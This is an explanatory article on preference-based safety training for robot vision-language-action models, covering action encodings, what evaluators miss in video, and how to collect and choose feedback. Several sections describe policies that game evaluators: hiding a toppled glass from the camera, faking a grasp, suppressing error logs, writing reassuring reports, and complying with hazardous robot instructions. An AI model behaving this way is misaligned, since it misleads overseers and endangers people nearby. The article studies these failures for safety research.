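# Preference-based safety training for models that output movements

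## How robot models act, and what preference training would have to do

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. Chatbot developers use it to make answers more helpful and to make models refuse dangerous requests. Since 2022, robotics researchers have built large models that take camera images and a written instruction and output motor commands, and some of them now want to train these models with RLHF. But a motor command is hard for a person to judge, because it is a short list of numbers whose effect depends on where the robot is and what is next to it.

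Take a robot arm that must put a cup on a shelf. A glass stands beside the arm's path, and the arm should not knock it over.

### Policies, trajectories, reward and cost

The trained model that chooses the arm's movements is its *policy*. The *state* is the whole situation at one instant: the joint angles, the cup in the gripper, where the glass stands and how full it is. The policy receives only partial information about the state, called an *observation*. *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of the field by Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), describes an observation as one or more camera images plus, on some robots, readings from the robot's joints. From the observation the policy computes an *action*, the next command to the motors. The arm moves, the state changes, and the cycle repeats with a new observation. The sequence of states and actions in one run is a *trajectory*. Because a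 robot can log observations but not full states, a trajectory in practice looks like $(o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_T)$.

A *reward* is a number that scores how well a run is going. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, pushes the policy towards trajectories with a high total reward. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, uses a reward that fits almost any task: −1 for every step, 0 on the last step if the run succeeds, and a large penalty on the last step if it fails. Their arms take 50 steps a second, so a ten-second run that ends with the cup on the shelf would score about −500, and a twelve-second run that swings wide around the glass would score about −600. The careful run therefore scores lower, unless the quicker run topples the glass and the person labelling the runs counts that as a failure. Amin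 and colleagues do count some mishaps as failures, such as spilling the coffee in their espresso task. But a run that narrowly misses the glass would still get no penalty for the near miss.

*Cost* is a second number, separate from reward, that counts or weighs safety violations. If a toppled glass costs 1 and everything else costs 0, the expected cost of a run is just the chance of toppling the glass. A *safety limit* $b$ caps that expectation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, look for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

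$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le b,$$

leaving aside a discount that they put on later steps. With $b = 0.01$, the arm may knock over one glass in a hundred runs on average, and no gain in speed buys it a second one.

### From a camera image to a motor command

The large models that control robots are called *vision-language-action models*, or VLAs. Li and colleagues divide them into three parts. A visual encoder turns each camera image into a sequence of feature vectors, a language model combines those vectors with the words of the instruction, and an action decoder turns the result into commands. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text from the web, then fine-tune it on demonstrations, many of them recordings of people steering a robot by remote control. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan's robotics team, describes a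 model trained on 15,060 hours of robot data across 12 kinds of robot.

This fine-tuning is a form of imitation that measures only how far the policy's action is from the demonstrator's, so a two-centimetre error counts the same in empty air as it does next to the glass.

The Meituan model also gives a clear picture of a single action. For each arm it outputs ten numbers: three for the gripper's position, six for its orientation, and one for its grip, from 0 (fully open) to 1 (fully closed). An action for the cup might look like this, with invented values:

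$$[\,0.45,\ 0.10,\ 0.30,\ 0,\ 0,\ -1,\ 0,\ 1,\ 0,\ 0.8\,]$$

The first three numbers place the gripper 45 cm in front of the arm's base, 10 cm to the left and 30 cm up. The middle six point it straight ahead, and 0.8 is a fairly tight grip.

Other robots take joint angles instead. Amin and colleagues control two six-joint arms, each with a gripper, so each action is 14 numbers. At 50 actions a second, that is 700 numbers a second, or 140,000 over the 200 seconds their espresso task allows. Robots with legs and fingers need more numbers per action. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that controls a full humanoid, including a hand that can move in 22 independent ways.

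Early VLAs had a language model produce such numbers as tokens, the units of text it predicts. *OpenVLA* (2024), an open-source model, divides the range of each number into 256 bins and gives each bin its own token. The vocabulary had room for only 100 new tokens, so the bin tokens replaced the 256 least-used existing ones. *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) explains that bins typically follow the quantiles of the training data, which keeps a few extreme movements from stretching the scale. RT-2, an earlier Google model, outputs an action as a line of text, such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127", an example from *Open X-Embodiment* (2023).

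More recent models tend to generate the continuous numbers directly, according to *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026). *ScaleVLA* (2026), which presents a model with 552 billion parameters, describes one common technique, flow matching. In training, the developers mix a stretch of demonstrated actions $A$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to get $(1-u)\,\epsilon + u A$, with $u$ between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict $A - \epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. At run time it starts from pure noise and takes four steps along its own predicted direction to reach a sequence of actions. The Meituan team trains on tokens first and then switches to flow matching, because the token encoding loses some precision.

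The usual RLHF algorithms raise the probability of outputs that people like. A token model gives every action an explicit probability, but this probability is hard to compute for flow-matching models. Amin and colleagues give this as the reason why such algorithms are hard to apply to them.

With either technique, many VLAs now output several future actions at once, called a *chunk*. On one simulated tabletop benchmark, the ScaleVLA model outputs 16 actions and executes eight before it plans again. At 50 actions a second, eight actions would last 0.16 seconds, during which the arm moves without a fresh look at the scene. Li and colleagues call this gap a "blind spot". If somebody nudges the glass towards the arm just after a chunk begins, the arm still carries out the rest of the chunk.

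### What RLHF does for text, and what movement changes

RLHF for a chatbot works roughly like this. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a *reward model*, a second network that gives higher scores to the answers people tend to prefer. They then use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to write answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In symbols, training maximises $\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $r$ is the reward model's score, $D$ measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only reliable near the answers that people judged. A policy that moves far enough from the starting model will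 produce outputs that score well but that nobody would like. Li and colleagues credit these methods with substantially improving the safety of text models.

Nothing in that recipe is specific to text. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried its core on simulated robots in 2017, before it became well known through chatbots. Li and colleagues mention several ways of applying it to VLAs, such as judging physical runs and comparing pairs of trajectories. Zhang and colleagues, however, argue that developers cannot apply the safety methods of text models, including RLHF, directly to VLAs. The recipe does rely on some conveniences of text that movement lacks.

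A chatbot's evaluator can read the model's output directly, but nobody can read a robot model's 700 numbers a second. A robot's evaluator has to watch the resulting movement, on video or in person. That movement also depends on everything between the command and the result, such as the motors, friction, and the weight of a cup. Judging the result also makes it hard to tell which actions were at fault. A five-second clip at 50 actions a second contains 250 actions, and the judgment "this clip is worse" doesn't identify which of them made the robot's elbow hit a glass.

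Whether a movement is safe also depends on the robot's surroundings. The movement described by the ten numbers above is safe if the glass stands 20 cm to the right of the gripper's path, but it breaks the glass if the glass is in the way. The safety of text depends on context too, but instructions for making a poison are dangerous almost anywhere they appear. A reward model for movement has to score an action together with its surroundings, so evaluators have to judge actions in enough different surroundings for the scores to stay accurate in a new kitchen.

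A developer can hold back a chatbot's answer until a filter has checked it, but a robot's action takes effect as the motors execute it. A careless sweep of the elbow can tip a glass in a fraction of a second. Li and colleagues warn that the delay added by a safety check can make even a correct decision useless. A developer could in principle check each chunk before the motors execute it, but the check would have to predict where the arm and the glass are about to be. Safety therefore depends more on training, because the robot often carries out the policy's first choice of movement.

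Trial and error is also slower and more destructive on a physical robot. RLHF needs the model to produce some bad outputs so that people can mark them down. In a laboratory, a bad answer from a chatbot wastes a minute of somebody's time, but a bad movement can break a glass or the robot's arm, and somebody has to clean up and reset the scene before the next run. Simulation avoids the real breakage, but according to *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026), most robot simulators do not measure damage. A run counts as a success if the cup reaches the shelf, even if the arm broke a glass on the way. *OopsieVerse* introduces a plug-in that gives every object a health score out of 100 and lowers it for excessive force, extreme temperatures or contact with liquid. People choose the thresholds but do not judge the runs. The score can register a broken glass, but not that the arm passed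 closer to the glass than anyone in the room would have liked.

### Two kinds of harm

A robot can do harm by obeying a harmful instruction, or by carrying out a harmless instruction dangerously.

The first is close to the problem chatbots have, but refusals learned in text transfer poorly to robot control. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven leading general-purpose models five hazardous tasks. In one, the robot is told to stab "the thing that's not the bread", which is a baby doll lying next to the loaf. The models refused 73% of the time when a user asked in text for step-by-step instructions, but only 18% to 25% of the time, depending on the interface, when they controlled a simulated two-armed robot. On a physical robot, six of the models refused in 18% of the 612 trials in which they commanded gripper positions.

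*HazardArena* (2026) tested a VLA rather than a chat model steering an arm. It pairs safe instructions with unsafe ones that call for the same motion. The study fine-tuned π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, on only the safe instructions and ran it on a real arm. The model completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the unsafe ones. Adding examples of refusal to the fine-tuning data sharply reduced the completion rate on unsafe tasks, while the rate on safe tasks stayed about the same.

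The cup and the glass are an example of the other kind, where the task is acceptable but the robot can do damage while carrying it out. A robot shouldn't refuse to put a cup on a shelf. In each of the 32 household tasks in *OopsieVerse*, the robot can likewise reach the goal by a shortcut that does damage or by another route that does no harm.

The border between the two kinds of harm is not sharp. Four of the five tasks that Sun and colleagues used sound mundane, such as "put the can on the burner", where the can holds compressed air. The models went along with that instruction in 174 runs, and none of those transcripts mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability. One workable test is whether the instruction can be carried out safely. The cup task passes, because a person comparing two clips can pick the one where the arm keeps clear of the glass. There is no safe way to heat the can,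 so an evaluator has no good clip to choose unless one shows the arm staying put. Preference training on movements therefore has most to offer against the second kind of harm, where a safe movement exists, and refusal training is the more natural tool for the first.

Roboticists often divide safety differently. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey, separates physical safety, which concerns unsafe contact at close range, from behavioural safety, which concerns unsafe decisions in open, partly observed environments. Google uses the term "semantic safety", which in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) covers the many commonsense constraints of working around people and so includes much more than refusing harmful instructions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model card for a VLA that outputs only numerical actions, recommends a separate reasoning model for semantic safety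 and low-level controllers for collisions, balance and force.

The wine glass is a case between those layers. A collision controller can keep the arm from touching the glass if it is on the controller's map. But the arm should stay farther from a full wine glass than from an empty plastic beaker, and perhaps move more slowly near it. It is hard to imagine anyone writing a rule for every object in a kitchen. People watching the arm on camera may be able to judge each case, if the glass is in view.

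## What evaluators can and cannot see in a movement

Evaluators usually judge a robot's behaviour from video, which shows some hazards clearly and leaves out others.

Evaluators can often judge a movement by watching it, even if they can't read the motor commands behind it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how researchers trained a simulated robot to do backflips using about 900 comparisons between short clips, which took one evaluator less than an hour. The evaluator only had to recognise a good backflip. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, but it produced a less elegant backflip.

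People also notice more in a run than whether the task succeeded. In *RoboArena* (2025), a project that tests robot policies in the real world, evaluators rate how far each of two policies got with a task and then say which they preferred. The preference disagreed with the ratings in 11% of comparisons, often because an evaluator had a clear favourite between two equally incomplete runs. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three model judges with RoboArena's evaluators. The model judges gave high scores to unsafe contact, sloppy execution and shortcuts that people rejected. In a test on the researchers' own robot, the scores kept rising when a lid hit a bowl that the instruction had said to avoid. Tian and colleagues treat the human judgements as correct, so their study cannot show what people miss.

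### What video hides

A well-placed camera shows an arm's path, a collision, a fall or a spill, but it does not show force directly. The standard versions of some simulated robot tasks subtract points for large torques, meaning strong twisting forces at the joints. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) removed those penalties before running the experiments in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They reasoned that a supervisor cannot see torque, so a reward that includes it is a poor stand-in for people's preferences between clips. This was sensible for testing how well comparisons could replace a known reward, but evaluators' inability to see torque is a problem for safety. If two clips look the same but the motors push much harder in one, comparisons will not teach a policy to avoid the harder push.

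Force leaves some visible traces. *Visualisation ergonomics and robotic surgery*, a review, reports that experienced surgeons use the way tissue deforms as a substitute for touch. In one test with 25 surgeons, 67% of the experts could tell which quarter of a membrane held a metal clip, compared with 37% of the non-experts. People can also judge an object's weight from the way a humanoid robot lifts it. In an experiment in *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way*, people watched a robot lift identical-looking objects of 100 to 400 grams. They judged the weights as accurately as when a person did the lifting, but the experimenters had made the robot's motion vary with weight as a person's does.

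These cues are of limited use for the cup and the glass. A glass hardly deforms before it cracks, and a policy may not move as a person would. *Visual cues of soft-tissue behaviour in minimal-invasive and robotic surgery* reports that even surgeons find it harder to estimate force without touch, and suggests that movements across the picture are easier to assess. A hot pan can look like a cold one, so heat may not be visible at all.

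Evaluators also have trouble judging distance from the camera. If the arm passes two centimetres to the left of the glass, a camera in front of the table shows the gap. If it passes two centimetres behind the glass, the same camera shows an overlap that could mean either contact or a comfortable margin. OpenAI's researchers ran into this problem when training a simulated robot to grasp objects. The policy learned to put the gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators estimate depth.

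Some events happen outside the camera's view. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, collected 1,117 videos of real robots and labelled whether each camera view showed enough to judge the task. More than a third of the single views showed only part of the evidence or too little of it. The labels cover the task, not safety, and the share may well be higher for safety, because people tend to point cameras at the cup and the shelf, and the robot's elbow can hit something a metre away.

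Evaluators also cannot see what happens after a clip ends. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds, which could show an arm nudging a glass to the edge of a table but miss the glass falling a second later. Their evaluators could mark two clips as impossible to compare, but that option only helps people who suspect they have missed something.

A video shows what the robot did, but not what it would have done if conditions had been slightly different. An arm that steers around a glass and an arm that follows a fixed path can produce the same clip, but if the glass were moved five centimetres into that path, only the first arm would miss it. An evaluator cannot tell which arm is which from the original clip, however carefully they watch it, so somebody has to move the glass and run the policy again.

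### Training on a partial view

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what RLHF does when evaluators see only part of what happened, a condition called *partial observability*. Two runs of the cup task illustrate the argument.

In run A, the arm swings wide of the glass and moves slowly. The run is worth 5, and the evaluator sees it that way. In run B, the arm takes the short route, and its elbow knocks over the glass outside the camera's view. A quick run that left the glass standing would be worth 6, and knocking it over subtracts 3, so run B is worth 3. The evaluator sees a quick run and no accident, so run B looks worth 6.

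In the model, the evaluator watches observations $O(s)$ of the true sequence of states $s$ and forms a belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$, which gives a probability to each sequence $s'$ that might lie behind the video. The run then looks as valuable as the average over that belief:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s'),$$

where $G$ is the true return, or total reward, of a run. The evaluator prefers run 1 to run 2 with probability

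$$\sigma\big(k\,[G_{\text{obs}}(s_1) - G_{\text{obs}}(s_2)]\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where a larger $k$ means fewer slips. With $k = 1$, the evaluator prefers run B to run A 73% of the time. With the glass in view, the figure would be 12%.

Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything, so with enough comparisons it recovers $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$. The policy it trains maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$, the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$ over the policy's runs, when it should maximise $J$, the average of $G$. In this example, the policy therefore produces more runs like B.

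Lang and colleagues measure the evaluator's mistakes with two quantities. The *overestimation error* of a run is $E^+ = \max(0, G_{\text{obs}} - G)$, and the *underestimation error* is $E^- = \max(0, G - G_{\text{obs}})$. Write $\bar{E}^+(\pi)$ and $\bar{E}^-(\pi)$ for their averages over the runs of a policy $\pi$. Then, relative to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$,

- $\pi$ shows *deceptive inflation* if $\bar{E}^+(\pi) > \bar{E}^+(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$;
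- $\pi$ shows *overjustification* if $\bar{E}^-(\pi) < \bar{E}^-(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $J(\pi) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

A policy that always produces run B shows deceptive inflation relative to one that always produces run A, because its overestimation error is 3 instead of 0 and it appears to be worth 6 instead of 5. "Deceptive" is a strong word for this, since the definition involves only averages. Both this policy and the one that put the gripper in front of the camera could arise without any plan to fool anyone, because training reinforced movements that looked good.

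Overjustification is the opposite problem, where a policy gives up too much real value to make a good impression. Suppose the evaluator has become suspicious and now thinks every quick run has an even chance of having toppled a glass out of view. Every quick run then looks worth 4.5, halfway between 3 and 6. Suppose also that a policy has learned to take the short route without ever touching the glass. Its runs are worth 6, but the evaluator prefers run A, which looks worth 5. Training on these preferences pushes the policy toward run A, which loses a point of real value to remove an underestimation error of 1.5.

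Lang and colleagues prove that RLHF must produce deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when three conditions hold. First, the same state always gives the same observation, which is roughly true of a fixed camera. Second, RLHF has unlimited comparisons and finds a policy $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ that maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$. Third, $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ does not maximise $J$, and some policy $\pi^*$ that maximises $J$ does not maximise $J_{\text{obs}}$. Both failures are measured by comparing $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ with $\pi^*$.

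The reason is short. For every run, $G_{\text{obs}} - G = E^+ - E^-$, so for every policy

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-.$$

Going from $\pi^*$ to $\pi_{\text{obs}}$, $J_{\text{obs}}$ rises and $J$ falls, so the left side rises. The right side must rise too, so $\bar{E}^+$ goes up or $\bar{E}^-$ goes down. A rise in $\bar{E}^+$ is deceptive inflation, because $J_{\text{obs}}$ has also risen. A fall in $\bar{E}^-$ is overjustification, because $J$ has also fallen.

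Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) express the same result differently in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. A worse policy can rank first only if the extra error in its favour is at least as large as the true value it loses. Run B loses 2 compared with run A and gains 3 in error. This suggests that hidden hazards are most dangerous when ignoring them makes the visible part of the run quicker or smoother, because training then pushes the policy towards ignoring them. If toppling the glass saved no time, run B would look no better than run A, and training would merely fail to discourage it.

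Lang and colleagues model an evaluator who computes expected values and then chooses with a bit of noise. They admit that this is unrealistic, but they call it an optimistic assumption and expect practical problems to be at least as bad. They also assume that the policy sees the full state, which no robot does. The short argument above doesn't use that assumption, so it also applies to a policy that has not detected the glass.

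It matters more that the evaluator doesn't know which policy produced the clip. An ideal reasoner who knew exactly what the policy was and how the environment works would get the averages right without watching anything. Real evaluators know much less, but a developer could tell them how often the policy has knocked things over in tests. In the cup example, an evaluator who puts the chance of a toppled glass above one in three prefers run A to an unexplained quick run. The drawback is that this evaluator also prefers run A to unexplained quick runs that were careful.

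The experiments in the paper are small, and none involves a robot or a human evaluator. A simulated evaluator reads a log while an AI agent installs software. In one task, the agent can suppress error messages. When the evaluator thought an empty log was equally likely to mean a hidden failure or no attempt, standard RLHF produced a policy that suppressed the errors. In another task, a silent log could mean that the installation had succeeded or that the agent had skipped it. Training with an evaluator who was 90% confident of success produced a policy that skipped the installation, while 10% confidence produced one that printed long, unwanted logs. An installation command is easy to understand, but the evaluators still went wrong because they couldn't see its consequences, so illegible movement is not the only worry.

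### When feedback still identifies the true return

Standard RLHF causes part of the problem because it does not account for the evaluator's limited view. If developers knew exactly what evaluators believe after each video, could they infer the true return from the evaluators' choices?

Sometimes they could. The choices reveal only averages of $G$ under the evaluator's beliefs. Lang and colleagues write those averages as $\mathbf{B}G$, where the matrix $\mathbf{B}$ has a row of beliefs for each possible video. If adding some function $G'$ to the return leaves all of these averages unchanged, so that $\mathbf{B}G' = 0$, then no comparison can detect the change. Not every $G'$ counts, because a return has to be a sum of rewards for individual states. With $\Gamma$ for the matrix that turns rewards into returns, the choices identify $G$ up to an added constant exactly when

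$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma = \{0\}.$$

In words, no possible return function other than zero may average out to zero in every video.

The cup task fails this test if no camera ever covers the glass. If a run is worth 6 with the glass intact and 3 with it toppled, an evaluator who thinks one quick run in three topples the glass would value a quick run at $\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 6 + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 3 = 5$. The evaluator would also value it at 5 if those values were 4 and 7. Both sets of values lead to the same choices, but a policy trained on the second, incorrect set would knock glasses over on purpose. A reward model could avoid this if it had access to the full state and treated toppled glasses the same wherever they were, because it could then learn from other clips that people dislike them. The comparisons alone can't justify that extra assumption.

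In four tests on the software tasks, standard RLHF never found the best policy. A version that knew the simulated evaluator's beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck because the feedback was still ambiguous. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the return. But in a kitchen, someone still has to specify what a person believes about everything off camera. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling beliefs about only a few important features, such as whether anything broke, but it may be easier to show the evaluator more.

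### Showing evaluators more

Adding cameras improved the performance of some model judges in tests by Liang, Lin and colleagues. All five judges that take each camera as a separate input did better with one poor view and two extra cameras than with a single good view. Another judge, which received the views tiled into one picture, did not improve. Changing the main camera altered the verdict more often than running the same input twice. None of the judges could indicate that the evidence was insufficient, which a person can do if the interface offers that option. Most of the judges that compared pairs of images still gave a verdict of progress when the view contained no evidence about the task.

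There is less evidence about human evaluators. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) asked 31 participants to compare the same simulated robot drives in virtual reality, in video from above and in first-person video. Participants felt more confident in virtual reality than with either kind of video, and they reported a clearer sense of space than with first-person video. The consistency of their preferences and the resulting trained policies also differed between interfaces. However, greater confidence doesn't show that participants judged the drives more accurately, and the researchers had removed all drives that ended in a collision. The study therefore can't show whether virtual reality helps people catch a collision that they would miss on a flat screen.

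More views won't show force, but a developer can draw force onto the picture. *Visualizing Impedance Control in Augmented Reality for Teleoperation* (van den Brandt, van Beek and Torta, 2026) tested this with 17 people who steered two robot arms by remote control. The display showed how far each gripper was from the position the controller was pulling it towards, which indicates how hard the gripper pushes. The operators lifted a box 24% faster with the display. There was no significant change when they slid the box, a task where precise force matters less. *Improving training of laparoscopic tissue manipulation skills using various visual force feedback* (Smit, Spruit and colleagues, 2016) applied a similar idea to surgical training, comparing three ways of showing medical students how hard they were pressing on tissue.

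All of these people were doing the task themselves and could adjust their grip in response. An evaluator only watches, and has to know whether 20 newtons is a lot. It may be fine on a saucepan and far too much on a wine glass. The robot also has to sense the force, and a sensor in the gripper doesn't measure force at the elbow. If the sensors measure the force, a developer could skip the evaluator and penalise it in code, as the torque penalties did. People would then be most useful for deciding how much force is acceptable on each object.

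Evaluators can wait to judge harm that comes after the clip ends. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested delayed judgment in *RLHS*, using chatbots that give shopping advice. In ordinary RLHF, the evaluator rates the advice straight away, which rewards a chatbot for claiming that a television has a feature it lacks. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a second model simulates what happens after the purchase, and the evaluator rates the advice after seeing the simulation. A language model stood in for the evaluator during training, but 200 people tested the resulting chatbots. Right after the conversation, they gave similar ratings to chatbots trained with hindsight (3.69 out of 5) and without it (3.74). Once they learned whether the product met their needs, the ratings were 3.71 with hindsight training and 2.65 without. 23% regretted their decision with hindsight training,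 compared with 64% without. The real value of their decisions, on a scale from −1 to 1, averaged 0.43 with hindsight training and −0.16 without.

For a robot, the simplest way to show evaluators the outcome of a movement is to keep filming for another minute and then show them the whole table. A simulator could show outcomes that take longer or are too dangerous to wait for. Liang, Hu and colleagues argue that a chatbot gains nothing from errors in the simulated outcomes, because the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot said. This advantage is weaker for a robot, because a simulation of its next minute has to start from where the robot left things. If the simulator wrongly keeps a glass upright when it overhangs the table's edge, training can favour leaving glasses there. Liang, Hu and colleagues also leave open how to handle outcomes that unfold over several stages, which are common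 in a kitchen.

The easiest remedy is to describe the run in words, for example "the elbow touched the glass at second four", but words lose detail. Tian and colleagues found that a model judge agreed better with people when its examples of robot failures included videos than when they were only text. A bigger problem arises if the robot's own model writes the description. If evaluators reward runs that come with a reassuring report, training can make the reports more reassuring without improving the movements. Lang and colleagues warn of a similar case, in which an AI system manages somebody's savings and reports growth while the money shrinks. They leave such cases out of their analysis, which assumes that observations depend only on the state of the world.

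A separate monitor is a better choice for writing the description. Li, Liu and colleagues propose a system in which a monitor reads the full record of a run and points out deception, and a verifier checks each claim against the record before penalising the agent. They prove that with a perfect verifier and a large enough penalty, the agent does not benefit from deception, and that this still holds with some verifier error. They tested the system only on language agents. For a robot arm, the record would include joint angles, motor currents and footage from every camera, so a monitor could catch a jolt at the elbow that the evaluator's video missed, but it would miss the arm touching a glass if the contact was too light for the joint sensors and no camera covered the glass.

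## Collecting judgements of robot behaviour, and how reliable they are

Once evaluators can see enough of a run, developers have to decide what to ask them. An evaluator can pick the better of two clips, give a clip a score, mark it safe or unsafe, or step in and correct the robot. These judgements take different amounts of effort to collect, and a policy can learn different things from each.

### Comparing, rating, labelling and correcting

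In preference-based training, people usually choose between two behaviours, which requires no training in robotics and no agreement on what "seven out of ten" means. Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, asked people to compare walks in an exoskeleton, a motorised frame that moves the wearer's legs. Few people have a reference point for such a walk, and the researchers argue that wearers can compare two walks more easily and reliably than they can score one.

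A comparison of two clips gives at most one bit of information, and only about which clip is better. If a robot arm hits a glass in both clips, the evaluator still has to choose one as better. Thousands of such answers could rank every clip in a dataset without showing where acceptable behaviour begins. Comparisons therefore suit matters of degree, such as whether a wider path around the glass is worth two extra seconds, but on their own they are a poor basis for a safety limit.

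A rating places each clip on a scale, such as 1 to 5, so ten clips need ten judgements and a developer can see if all ten were bad. But one evaluator may give a 3 where another gives a 4, and the same person may become stricter over an afternoon. Developers usually have several people rate each clip to reduce this inconsistency, which multiplies the number of judgements needed. A single number also doesn't show why a clip scored badly, since a 2 could mean that the arm dropped a cup or that it brushed against a glass. Ratings work best for testing finished policies, where developers want a score they can compare with last month's.

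A safe/unsafe label is quick to give and supplies the fixed reference point that comparisons lack. It also matches the definition of cost most directly, because cost counts violations. But most labels are the same, so each one carries little information. If one run in a hundred knocks over a glass, a correct label carries about 0.08 bits on average, and an evaluator has to watch about twelve clips to supply the one bit that a perfect comparison could. Labels also don't distinguish an arm that misses the glass by a centimetre from one that misses it by thirty.

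Diaz (2026), in *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation*, measured a similar loss for labels that record only success or failure. Two systems tied on about 75% of test cases when Diaz compared them by success alone, and on about 35% when the comparison also included how quickly each made progress. The data come from software agents and simple simulated tasks, and no people judged the runs. But any yes/no label has this problem when one answer is much more common. Yes/no labels are the right choice where safe and unsafe behaviour are easy to tell apart, as with a collision, a spill or a fall, and where developers can find enough unsafe clips for people to label.

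In a correction, a person shows the robot what it should have done, for example by pushing the arm onto a wider path. This shows how the movement should change as well as whether it was acceptable, but it takes more effort. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) compared 12 people who answered comparison questions with 12 others who corrected a robot arm by moving it by hand. On a standard workload questionnaire, physical demand averaged 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for corrections. Overall workload averaged 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for corrections, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

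Some corrections need no physical effort. A later exoskeleton study, *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), let users suggest a change after each walk, such as longer steps. The algorithm treats each suggestion as a preference for the suggested gait over the one the user just tried. In simulation, these suggestions helped the algorithm find good gaits sooner.

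In a takeover, the operator corrects the robot in the middle of a run, for example by seizing control when its elbow nears a glass. This prevents the accident and records roughly when things went wrong and how to recover. The timing is imprecise because a robot that takes 50 actions a second will take 25 more if the operator needs half a second to react, and the action at fault may be even earlier. The absence of a takeover also doesn't mean that the operator approved, because they may have looked away or not noticed the glass. Takeovers require a trained person to watch the robot constantly, so they make most sense on physical robots that need a supervisor anyway.

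### Choosing which clips to compare

Comparing two random clips often gives a developer little useful information, so it helps to choose the pairs carefully. A system that learns from comparisons can keep a collection of reward functions that might describe what the person wants, each with a probability. After every answer, it raises the probability of the functions that predicted the answer and lowers the probability of the rest. *Active query selection* uses these probabilities to choose the next pair.

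Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, chose each question to rule out as many candidate reward functions as possible. In simulated driving, their method found the desired reward function faster than methods that did not choose questions this way. But a question that is ideal by this measure can still be impossible for a person to answer.

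*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot that has to learn how fast a person would like it to reach for a plate. At the start, every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely. A reliable answer to whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second would rule out half of the possibilities, but the person cannot tell the two speeds apart.

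Bıyık and colleagues instead choose the question with the highest *information gain*,

$$I = H(q) - \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H(q \mid w)\big],$$

where $q$ is the person's answer, $w$ stands for what they want, and $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is high when the learner cannot predict the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the learner knew exactly what the person wanted, because the person finds the choice hard. A good question has a high first term and a low second one.

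To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a speed loses one point of value for every metre per second it differs from the person's ideal, and that people choose with the same noise as in the earlier cup example ($k = 1$). When the choice is between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s, almost everyone picks the speed they like better only 55% of the time, so the answer gives about 0.007 bits of information. When the choice is between 2 and 8 m/s, someone whose ideal is 3 m/s picks 2 about 98% of the time. People whose ideal is near 5 m/s still find the choice hard, but the average answer gives about 0.76 bits, roughly a hundred times as much.

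Bıyık and colleagues also prove that the older criterion gives its highest score to a pair of identical clips. The criterion measures how much weight an answer removes from the candidate reward functions before the system rescales the remaining weight. With identical clips, every candidate gives each answer a probability of one half, so either answer halves every candidate's weight. This scores as a large removal, even though rescaling restores the original weights.

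The researchers tested both criteria with 15 people in two simulations and 12 people watching a physical robot. Each person answered 30 questions per task, half from each criterion. Participants found the information-gain questions easier and, in the simulations, preferred the behaviour that resulted from them. In tests with simulated users, an "about equal" option also reduced wrong answers.

The evaluator has to wait while the system computes the best question. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) describes a compromise in which the system picks several pairs at once. Several people can then answer in parallel, but the system can't use the answers to the first pair in a batch to choose the last.

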